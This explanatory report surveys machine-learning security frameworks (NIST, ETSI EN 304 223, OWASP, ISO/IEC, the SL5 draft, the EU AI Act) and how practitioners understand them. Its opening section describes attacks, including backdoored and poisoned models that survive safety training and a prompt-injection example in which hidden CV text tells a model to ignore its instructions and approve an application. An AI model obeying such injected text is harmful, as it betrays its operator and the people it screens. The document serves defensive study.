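# Security frameworks for machine learning systems and whether practitioners can understand them

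## What is a security framework for machine learning, and what would it mean to understand one?

A security framework for machine learning is a published document on how organisations can protect systems that learn from data against attackers. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have issued dozens. Some list threats, others assign duties or recommend measures, and many do a little of each. Most of their intended readers have other work to do, such as building products, running servers or managing projects.

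A machine learning (ML) model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in conventional software. A training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. A spam filter, for example, learns from labelled emails, and a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns to predict the next fragment of text from an enormous collection of text. An ML system is the deployed product or service around a model, together with its data, code and infrastructure. (Many of the documents say "AI system" instead.) Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn and predict, and of defences against them.

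### The life of an ML system and the attacks on it

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, divides the life of a system into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Splitting development into data collection and model training makes attacks easier to trace. An attack often enters at one stage and does its damage at another, so *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) draws each attack as an arrow from the step the attacker controls to the step where the harm appears.

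The main danger during data collection is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by inserting malicious data into its training set. Crude poisoning makes the model worse for everybody, which tends to show up in routine accuracy figures. A backdoor is much harder to notice. The attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and gives them all the same false label. The model learns to connect the mark with the label, and behaves normally until somebody shows it an image with the mark. Training on web data makes poisoning easier. For example, some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. This example comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards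 and Technology (NIST).

Many organisations take a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. A tampered third-party model carries hidden behaviour that an attacker built in before the organisation received it. Researchers have planted backdoors that survive fine-tuning and later safety training. They have also built language models that look harmless at full precision and turn harmful only when the user compresses them to run on cheaper hardware.

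Once the system is in service, an attacker may need no more access than an ordinary customer has. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, often in a way that a person would overlook. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Attackers outside the laboratory can use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evasion attempts, in which the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

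Two other attacks at this stage extract information from the system. In model theft, also called model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to work out the model's parameters or build an imitation. The attacker then uses the copy to practise evasion. In training-data extraction, the attacker prompts the model to reproduce text it has memorised. Researchers have used a single sentence from a New York Times article to extract more of the article from language models, piece by piece.

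Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the text a language model reads. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score CVs, one of which contains invisible text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may well comply. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The attack is more dangerous when the model can act as well as write, since an attacker who steers a model with access to email can effectively use that access.

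The earlier stages recur during maintenance because many systems keep learning from new data. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users poisoned it within a day, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. A retired model or dataset still holds any confidential material that went into it, so ETSI's standard requires organisations to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when they decommission a system.

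### Why ordinary security helps but does not suffice

Familiar security measures address much of this. Access controls restrict who can reach the training data. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, reveals whether anybody has changed a downloaded model. Limits on the number of queries slow down model theft. An ML system is also software, so conventional security still applies to its passwords and servers. In a literature review, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) concludes that ML security has largely the same goals as general IT security but requires very different measures.

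One reason for the difference is that the attacker may never break in. Someone who edits a public web page, puts a sticker on a sign or asks a chatbot a long series of questions is using a channel that the operator left open on purpose. Another reason is that there may be no faulty line of code to repair. Engineers can often audit open-source software for flaws, but they may not be able to find a backdoor by inspecting a model's parameters.

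Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly 30 years old, but the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Blocking suspicious phrases helps little because an attacker can keep rewording them. David C therefore advises designers to assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and to restrict what the system can do when that happens. The post adds that many security professionals with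 experience of web applications think the two attacks are the same. This is an impression from conversations, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the SQL injection fix will seem more natural to people who know that attack well.

The widely used ML algorithms also lack the kind of proof that modern cryptography often rests on, which shows that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Engineers instead adopt many defences because they seem to work. Such defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that bypassed 10 methods for detecting evasion attempts and another that defeated 13 published defences. The approaches that have held up better against evasion reduce accuracy, take more computing time, or both. ETSI's standard warns readers that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after the controls have been applied.

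### The words the documents use

"Framework" is the broadest term, covering any published document that organises threats, duties or measures for securing ML systems, whatever its formal standing. A standard is a framework that a recognised standards body has adopted through a formal procedure. The definition in EU law, reprinted in ETSI's *Writing World Class Standards*, adds that compliance is not compulsory. But buyers write standards into contracts, and regulators may use them to set conditions for entering a market.

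A control is a measure that reduces a security risk, such as restricting who can change the training data. A provision is a numbered sentence in a standard that states a requirement or a recommendation. The two are easy to confuse because provisions often ask for controls, but one provision may ask for several controls, or only for a document or a conversation. A role is a category of organisation or person to which a framework assigns duties. Developer and System Operator are examples from ETSI's standard, and one company can be both. A practitioner is somebody who builds, deploys, operates or secures ML systems as part of their job. Frameworks mostly assign roles to organisations, so practitioners reading one have to work out which role their employer holds before they can tell which duties apply.

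The verbs in a standard have specific meanings that a newcomer might not expect. "Shall" marks a requirement, and Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing on the drafting of standards, explain that it is binding and that no deviation is permitted. Since standards are voluntary, this means that an organisation that departs from a "shall" cannot claim to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation and "may" gives permission, according to drafting advice for international standards on the website of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A single sentence can contain two of these verbs. Under one provision of ETSI's standard, a Developer or System Operator that works with an external provider shall carry out a due diligence assessment and should ensure that the provider follows the standard. Somebody who reads "should" as everyday English could easily miss that the organisation has to investigate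 its supplier but can still conform if the supplier turns out not to follow the standard.

Standards bodies also separate normative text, which specifies how to comply, from informative text, which explains. ETSI's drafting rules, as summarised on its help page *Requirements*, allow requirements only in normative documents. An implementation guide, which explains with examples how to meet a standard's provisions, is normally published as a technical report, so it cannot contain requirements ("shall" statements). A practitioner therefore needs both documents to learn what to do and how to do it.

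### Four things that "understanding" can mean

ETSI advises drafters to make a standard as easy to understand as its subject allows, including for readers who took no part in writing it. Each requirement should have only one possible interpretation, and there should be an obvious way to show that a product complies. The legal notice at the front of the security standard, however, limits its intended readers to professionals with enough experience to understand and interpret it. Such notices exist to limit liability, so the difference may not mean much. Neither text defines what readers must be able to do to show that they have understood a standard.

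Understanding a security framework can mean at least four different things, and one provision is enough to distinguish them. ETSI's standard requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others, so that recipients can verify the components.

At the most basic level, understanding a provision means being able to restate it, for example that whoever supplies a model must publish a fingerprint of each component so that the recipient can check that it is genuine. In a comprehension test of this ability, readers put the provision into their own words or answer questions about it, and assessors compare the answers with what the drafters meant. If competent readers interpret the provision differently, the problem is probably in the text.

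Knowing whether the provision applies is a separate skill. A hospital might download an open model and fine-tune it on its own records for internal use. The standard counts anyone who adapts a model as a Developer, so the hospital is a Developer, but it has no hashes to release because it passes no components on. A reader could recite the provision perfectly and still get both points wrong. To measure this skill, researchers can describe a set of organisations, ask readers which provisions bind each one, and score the answers against a key that experts agreed on beforehand. If the experts could not agree on a key, that would also be a finding.

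Practitioners must then choose a suitable action and carry it out. The provision doesn't specify which hash function to use or where to publish the hash. A team that posts the hash on the same server as the model has arguably complied, but an intruder who replaces the model can also replace the hash. Only a task study can test whether practitioners choose a suitable action and carry it out correctly. Practitioners receive a realistic system and the framework, then produce either a written plan, which tests only their choice of action, or preferably a working configuration, which also tests whether they can carry it out. A comparison group works without the framework, because skilled engineers might do the right thing anyway, and assessors judge the results without knowing which group produced them.

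Even a flawlessly implemented measure may not make the system safer. A customer can use a hash to detect that somebody swapped the model file in transit, but not to detect a backdoor that was in the model before the Developer computed the hash, since the fingerprint will still match. The right way to test whether a measure improves security is to have testers attack comparable systems with and without it, adapting their methods to the defence they meet. Vassilev and colleagues want the inventors of any new defence to try to break it themselves, and observe that the difficulty and time involved lead to less rigorous evaluations. Counting incidents is a weaker substitute. ETSI's standard notes that organisations will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so a year without recorded incidents may only mean that nobody detected them.

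When judging whether a document suits its readers, understandability covers the first three of these: saying what the document requires, telling which duties are one's own, and choosing suitable actions. Safety also depends on the quality of the advice. Success in one does not guarantee success in another. For example, a team may switch on a sound protection because it was a vendor's default, without being able to explain it.

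A survey of opinions measures none of the four directly. It records what people believe about their own understanding, and a reader who has confidently misread a provision will report that it was clear. Surveys can still show which passages readers find difficult and what they say keeps them from acting. Second-hand judgements call for the same caution. Appel writes that using the frameworks from NIST and from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, requires a high level of training that practitioners often lack. This may well be right, but it is based on a reading of the literature and not on watching anybody use the frameworks.

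Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups and collected both test results and self-ratings. Their questionnaire tested general knowledge of machine learning, and the researchers found everyone who returned it knowledgeable. For attacks, it only asked participants to rate their own familiarity, and by that measure few attacks were well known. The interviews came closer to testing knowledge of attacks, because participants had to explain how particular attacks would play out in a project of their own.

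## Which frameworks have been published, and what is each one for?

Documents on ML security often have similar titles but serve different purposes. Some describe attacks, while others set out what an organisation has to do, supply detailed controls, or explain how to run a risk programme that covers security among other concerns. An engineer deciding what to configure needs a catalogue of controls, while a manager who wants to know which attacks matter needs a catalogue of threats. Nearly all the documents are voluntary, and several of the American ones are unfinished.

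On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com article on NASA's response, so the new term covers the same systems. NIST is changing its communications to match but has left earlier documents as they were, and both terms can appear on a single web page. "SI" in a NIST title therefore doesn't mean that the document is only about very advanced systems.

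### Catalogues of threats

NIST AI 100-2, a catalogue of attacks and defences by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A bank worried about customers probing its fraud detector, for example, can look up the attacks that require only the ability to send queries. The final edition dates from March 2025. NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

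The draft focuses on agents, which are systems where a model carries out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser, and it has a separate index of attacks on them. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft is for people responsible for designing, developing, deploying, evaluating and governing AI systems, which covers almost everyone who works on them. But NIST says it aims to supply a common language for other standards and future practice guides, so the people who write those documents will probably read the draft most closely.

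MITRE ATLAS is organised around the course of an attack. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of the ways intruders break into ordinary computer networks. Each entry describes one technique and belongs to a tactic, which is the immediate aim the technique helps the attacker achieve, such as gaining access or stealing data. MITRE maintains ATLAS as a website, with case studies and a list of mitigations. Security analysts who know ATT&CK will find the layout familiar, but data scientists may not.

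The shortest catalogues come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. It has published similar top-ten lists for machine learning in general (2023), applications built on language models (first edition 2023) and agents (December 2025). Prompt injection ranks first in the 2025 language-model list. A developer can read one of these lists in an afternoon, and the ranking gives some idea of which risks to address first, though it rests largely on the contributors' judgement.

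An organisation can use these catalogues to check whether it has overlooked an attack, but they impose no duties for it to comply with.

### How British guidelines became a European standard

Organisations that want to know what to do need a set of requirements. The best-known set passed through four documents in about two years.

The first was *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with partner agencies in November 2023. The guidelines are advice, mainly for providers of AI systems, on design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

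The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built on them in a draft code, which it put out for public consultation in the summer of 2024. It published the final version, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), on 31 January 2025. The voluntary code is for organisations that develop and deploy AI systems, and it adds a phase for the end of a system's life. Each principle opens with pointers to related standards and publications, according to Regulation Tomorrow's legal commentary, *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* (2025).

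Many organisations that answered the consultation said guidance on implementing the code would help them. DSIT therefore commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos and a co-leader of OWASP's language-model list. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version.

The British government meant the code to become an international standard from the start, and planned to submit both documents to ETSI. ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The guide became a technical report, TR 104 128. In the slides for *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Cadzow (2025) described the specification as based on the British consultation.

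ETSI then turned the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. A technical specification needs approval only within ETSI, but a European Standard also goes to a vote of national standards organisations, under what the AI Standards Hub calls the European Norm Approval Procedure. These organisations approved EN 304 223, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports, and it was adopted on 8 December 2025. In its January announcement, ETSI (2026) presented the standard as reinforcing the principles of the earlier specification, so a team that has already worked through TS 104 223 should recognise most of it.

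Because of the change of status, ETSI set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for national bodies to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Serbia adopted the standard on 31 March 2026. National adoption adds the same voluntary standard to each country's catalogue, where buyers and regulators are more likely to find it.

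ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI life cycle, for everyone in the AI supply chain. "Global" is an ambition, since the standard is formally European, but organisations anywhere can download it for free and follow it. It does not cover academics who build AI systems only for research and will never deploy them.

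An organisation can conform to EN 304 223 without obtaining any other document, because the standard has no normative references (documents that a reader must also apply). Its 25 informative references include the implementation guide and TS 104 216, a specification for assessing whether a system meets the standard's provisions. ETSI also lists company frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon, a software tool from Nvidia, and both a superseded draft and the final version of the same NIST framework. For attacks, it cites the 2023 edition of NIST AI 100-2, although the 2025 edition had been out for more than eight months when ETSI adopted the standard.

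DSIT promised to update the UK code and guide to mirror the ETSI versions. In January 2026, the British technology trade association techUK expected the update soon (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026). Anyone working from the code should check that their copy matches the European text, particularly if a customer has asked for conformity with EN 304 223.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a second international document, ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. Older overviews still describe it as a project. The 2025 draft, ISO/IEC (2025), offers guidance to organisations of any type and size that develop or use AI systems. It covers the consequences of attacks and ways to detect and mitigate them. According to its scope, the published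 version, ISO/IEC (2026), still provides information to organisations, so it appears to remain guidance, unlike ETSI's EN 304 223, which contains "shall" provisions. ISO and IEC charge for their standards, which may matter to a small company deciding which of the two documents to read first.

### Catalogues of controls

Control catalogues are more detailed than requirements, which may leave the choice of measures open. The catalogue with the longest history is NIST's SP 800-53, which covers security and privacy controls in general. US federal agencies have to use it for their own information systems, and many companies use it by choice. Its baselines are ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm.

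NIST is adapting this catalogue to AI through overlays. An overlay starts from a baseline, adjusts the controls to suit a particular kind of system, and adds guidance on applying them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines the result as a fully specified set of controls, so an organisation would not have to select controls itself. NIST proposes five overlays: for adapting and using language-model assistants, for using and fine-tuning predictive models, for single agents, for several agents working together, and for AI developers.

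These overlays are not yet ready to apply. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project's home page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive-model overlay from January 2026.

NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) also assumes that the organisation has already implemented the baseline for moderate-impact systems. That is reasonable for a federal agency, but a start-up with a dozen employees is unlikely to have done so and would have a lot of ordinary security work to finish before the AI-specific additions made sense. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption, so the final version may be easier to adopt.

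The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix is a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It is a voluntary tool for organisations that build, supply or use AI services in the cloud.

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework is a catalogue of controls for American financial firms. A partnership led by the US Treasury, with executives from more than 100 financial institutions, announced it in February 2026. According to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, it contains 230 controls and is meant to suit both community and multinational banks. A firm first completes a questionnaire to establish how far it has adopted AI. A reference guide then gives examples of evidence that a control is in place, which most requirements documents leave to the reader. The framework is voluntary and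 covers more than security. The controls the article highlights for lawyers include checking suppliers, writing an acceptable-use policy and tracking customers' consent to the use of their data.

### Frameworks for managing risk

Management frameworks are mainly for the people who decide how an organisation handles risk. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), released on 26 January 2023, is a voluntary framework for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. It covers risks to individuals and society as well as to the organisation. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes how the AI RMF organises the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Only one of these characteristics is "secure and resilient", so an engineer defending against data poisoning will need a more specialised document.

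NIST has added profiles that apply the AI RMF to a particular technology or sector. The generative AI profile, published in July 2024, identifies 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. In April 2026 NIST issued a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, and it is also revising the original framework. Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update For Energy* (2026) predicts that the infrastructure profile will become a de facto standard for American energy companies, although NIST had only begun to develop it.

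NIST's Cyber AI Profile is much closer to the daily work of a security department. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a general list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of equipment or recovering from an incident. The profile is a "community profile", NIST's term for an application of the CSF to the shared interests of a group of organisations. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, in December 2025. For each outcome, the draft lists considerations under three headings: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A team that only wants to protect its own ML system can concentrate on the first.

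The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. Some commenters found its system of priorities unclear. It labelled each outcome 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational), and the last label invited confusion because "foundational" sounds like something to do first. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, sets out four options and favours dropping the priorities altogether. It argues that the right order differs between organisations such as a hospital and a shop, that it would soon go out of date, and that an organisation using two profiles could find their priorities in conflict. It also warns that a low rating might make it harder for a security team to justify spending on something that mattered greatly in its own case.

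These are good reasons for a document with such a broad audience. But readers with little experience would get a long list of considerations and have to decide for themselves where to begin. NIST replies that the explanations attached to each outcome will help organisations set their own priorities. This may be true of organisations that already employ someone who can weigh such explanations.

Commenters also objected to the draft's recurring phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST used where AI makes no material difference. Encrypting a model's parameters, for example, is much like encrypting any other stored data. But organisations differ in what they regard as standard, and some commenters thought the phrase might hide real differences. NIST prefers to say that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the organisation's cybersecurity programme. Like survey answers,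 these comments are opinions about the draft and don't measure how well anyone understood it.

NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but in November its renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as reviewing comments. Organisations can try out the preliminary version, but its structure is likely to change.

Unlike NIST's frameworks, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for which an organisation can obtain a certificate. It specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation governs its use of the technology. An annex contains 38 controls under nine objectives. Dhiman explains that accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years, with an audit each year. The auditors examine how the organisation runs its processes, so a certified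 company could still operate a model that is easy to fool with altered images.

Many organisations try to save effort by using crosswalks, tables that match the clauses of one framework to those of another. Dhiman argues that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU's AI Act can mislead, because matching clauses may apply to different things. The ISO standard governs an organisation, while the Act governs particular systems and the companies responsible for them, so an ISO certificate does not show compliance with the Act. Dhiman reached this conclusion by comparing the texts, and the legal point holds even though Dhiman has not tested the proposed alternative in the field.

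### Company guides and a draft for frontier laboratories

Companies and volunteers have produced guides that span these categories. Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 as a short set of principles, such as extending existing security measures to AI and automating defences. It reads as advice for companies that already have a security department. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide written by volunteers, is much more detailed. It describes threats together with the controls against them, which suits practitioners who want to find attacks and countermeasures in one document. Both guides are voluntary, and ETSI lists both among its informative references.

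The SL5 standard is for a far smaller audience, the frontier AI laboratories that train the most capable models. It is mainly meant to protect those models from theft or sabotage by a foreign state. SL5 stands for "Security Level 5", the highest level in a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the backing of a state.

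To defend against such an attacker, a laboratory would keep its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, it would hold the model's parameters in enclosures whose outgoing connections are physically too slow to copy the model out in a reasonable time. At one million bits per second, copying a one-terabyte file would take about three months. The limit would hold even if an intruder had defeated every other defence. It would also interfere with legitimate work, because laboratories may want to train a single model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this conflict among their open questions.

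The document is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, so that organisations already using those controls can see what is new. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips, because the aim is to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements include the chief information security officer of OpenAI and the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, with a note that this does not necessarily imply endorsement. The document is version 0.1 of a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force, dated March 2026. Despite its title, it is not a formal standard, as no recognised standards body has adopted it.

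The table gives the position of the main documents in December 2026. All of them are voluntary.

| Document | Publisher and date | Status in December 2026 | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | NIST, March 2025 | Final; draft successor open for comment | People who build, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems |
| Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | NCSC and CISA, November 2023 | Final; basis of the UK code | Mainly providers of AI systems |
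| AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | DSIT, January 2025 | Final; DSIT has promised to align it with ETSI's text | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |
| TS 104 223 | ETSI, April 2025 | Basis of EN 304 223 | The AI supply chain |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, December 2025 | Full European Standard | The AI supply chain |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC, October 2026 | Final | Organisations of any size that develop or use AI |
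| Control overlays for AI | NIST, since August 2025 | Concept paper and one outline | Organisations that use SP 800-53 |
| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST, January 2023 | Final; under revision | Organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST, December 2025 | Preliminary draft | Organisations managing the cybersecurity risks of AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Final; certification available | Organisations that provide, produce or use AI |
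| SL5 standard | SL5 Task Force, March 2026 | Preliminary draft, version 0.1 | Frontier AI laboratories |

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the documents in the table. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The Act does not prescribe particular controls.

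Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery. A model that ranks job applicants is therefore likely to fall under Article 15, but a company's spam filter is unlikely to.

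These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new dates were still only a political agreement when lawyers at Mondaq described them in May 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It did not change the substance of the cybersecurity duty.

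Since 2 August 2025, the Act has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This separate duty directly affects a handful of large developers. Most practitioners build on such models without being responsible for securing them.

The EU intends harmonised standards to supply the technical detail for high-risk systems. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). For the AI Act, the Commission gave the task to CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards organisations, whose cybersecurity draft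 is prEN 18282. Slow progress on the harmonised standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the postponement.

EN 304 223, ETSI's European Standard on the cybersecurity of AI, is not this harmonised standard, though the two are easy to confuse because of its subject and because it lists the Act among its references. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation that it supports. A company that follows EN 304 223 may well be better prepared for Article 15, because the two cover many of the same attacks, but it does not gain the presumption of conformity.

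Voluntary frameworks can also gain legal weight. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that American regulators and plaintiffs may come to use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced it in 2026.

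## Whom do the frameworks hold responsible for what?

Each publisher of a framework that assigns duties has drawn up its own list of the parties who can hold them. Some lists group organisations by their place in the supply chain, while others group people by their job. The word "developer" differs in meaning between documents, and in one case within a single document.

A bank that wants to catch fraudulent payments might download an open-weight language model, one whose parameters the maker has published for others to use. The data team prepares the bank's transactions and fine-tunes the model on them. The bank runs the model on servers rented from a cloud company, and its fraud analysts review the payments that the model flags. The security of this system depends on the bank, its data team, the model's maker, and the cloud company.

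### Roles for organisations

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 defines five roles. Developers are the organisations and individuals responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. System Operators are the organisations responsible for deploying or maintaining one in their infrastructure, including firms that do this for clients under contract. Data Custodians control permissions for the data and protect its integrity, or set the policies for its use. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. The definition of Affected entities is badly worded, but it seems to cover people and technologies affected by a system, whether or not they use it.

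Developers and System Operators have nearly all the duties. Only five provisions name Data Custodians among those who must act, and only one names End-users. Affected entities have no duties and appear in only one provision, which recommends that Developers and System Operators support them during and after a security incident.

Most of this wording comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), whose roles the government revised after its public consultation. ETSI extended the System Operator's role to ongoing maintenance and added notes that connect the roles to the EU's AI Act. According to these notes, a Developer can be a "provider" under the Act, and a System Operator can be a "deployer", and also a provider if it changes the system.

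The Act's own definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, are different. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. "Putting into service" includes first use by the organisation that built the system, so a company can be a provider without selling anything.

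The name on the product therefore matters in the Act, while ETSI's roles depend only on what an organisation does. Suppose a retailer pays a contractor to build a chatbot and launches it under the retailer's brand. The retailer is the provider under the Act. ETSI's standard clearly makes the contractor a Developer, and the retailer may be one too, depending on how broadly one reads "responsible for creating". Roles under the Act can also change after a sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Series* (2024) notes that a deployer counts as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.

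"Operator" has different meanings in the two documents. In the Act, it covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and several others. ETSI's "System Operator" is much narrower and corresponds most closely to the Act's deployer.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) bases its roles on the layers of a cloud service. A Cloud Service Provider supplies the infrastructure. A Model Provider develops, trains and distributes models, and an Orchestrated Service Provider runs the platform that connects models to a company's other systems. An Application Provider builds the product that people use. An AI Customer uses any of these services. The matrix also analyses who owns each control objective, so responsibility can differ between controls. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) explains that this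 matters because several companies often share responsibility for one AI system.

Appendix A of NIST's AI RMF groups "AI actors" by the tasks they perform rather than giving organisations a fixed set of roles. The ten groups of tasks include design, development, deployment, procurement, and governance and oversight, and the people in them range from data engineers to boards of directors. The appendix also adds outside parties, such as suppliers ("third-party entities") and the communities that a system affects. The groups overlap a good deal. For example, data scientists belong to both design and development, and end users appear both under deployment and in a category of their own.

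### Roles for employees

As a Developer, the bank still has to divide its duties among its staff. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing them into eight roles. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the practice of releasing, monitoring and retraining models in regular service, and SecMLOps adds security to every stage. The table adds an example of what the person in each role might do at the bank.

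| Role | Security work | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Business stakeholder | Sets security strategy and policy | Decides how much missed fraud the bank can tolerate |
| Solution architect | Designs security into the system and analyses threats | Decides whether transactions may leave the bank's own network |
| Data scientist | Trains models that resist attacks and protect private data | Fine-tunes the model and tests it on disguised fraud |
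| Data engineer | Secures the collection and preparation of data | Restricts who can change the fraud labels |
| Software engineer | Writes secure code around the model | Builds the screen that the fraud analysts use |
| DevOps engineer | Secures the automated steps that build and release software | Blocks a release that fails its security checks |
| MLOps engineer | Coordinates the four technical roles above, and deploys and monitors the model | Replaces the model when its accuracy drops |
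| SecMLOps engineer | Assesses security, monitors for attacks and leads the response to incidents | Investigates why the model has stopped noticing one type of fraud |

Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves on who should know about attacks on models. They write that the data scientist specialises in adversarial machine learning, but their table of roles lists that knowledge under the data engineer and secure data ingestion under the data scientist. The two entries have probably been swapped. A manager who wrote job advertisements from the table would look for the wrong skills in both posts.

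The eight roles are a proposal based on a literature review. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a pedestrian detection system and test how security measures affect the system's performance. These experiments can show that a defence works, but not that a team is better off dividing its work this way. Many teams also have fewer than eight people, so somebody would have to hold several roles.

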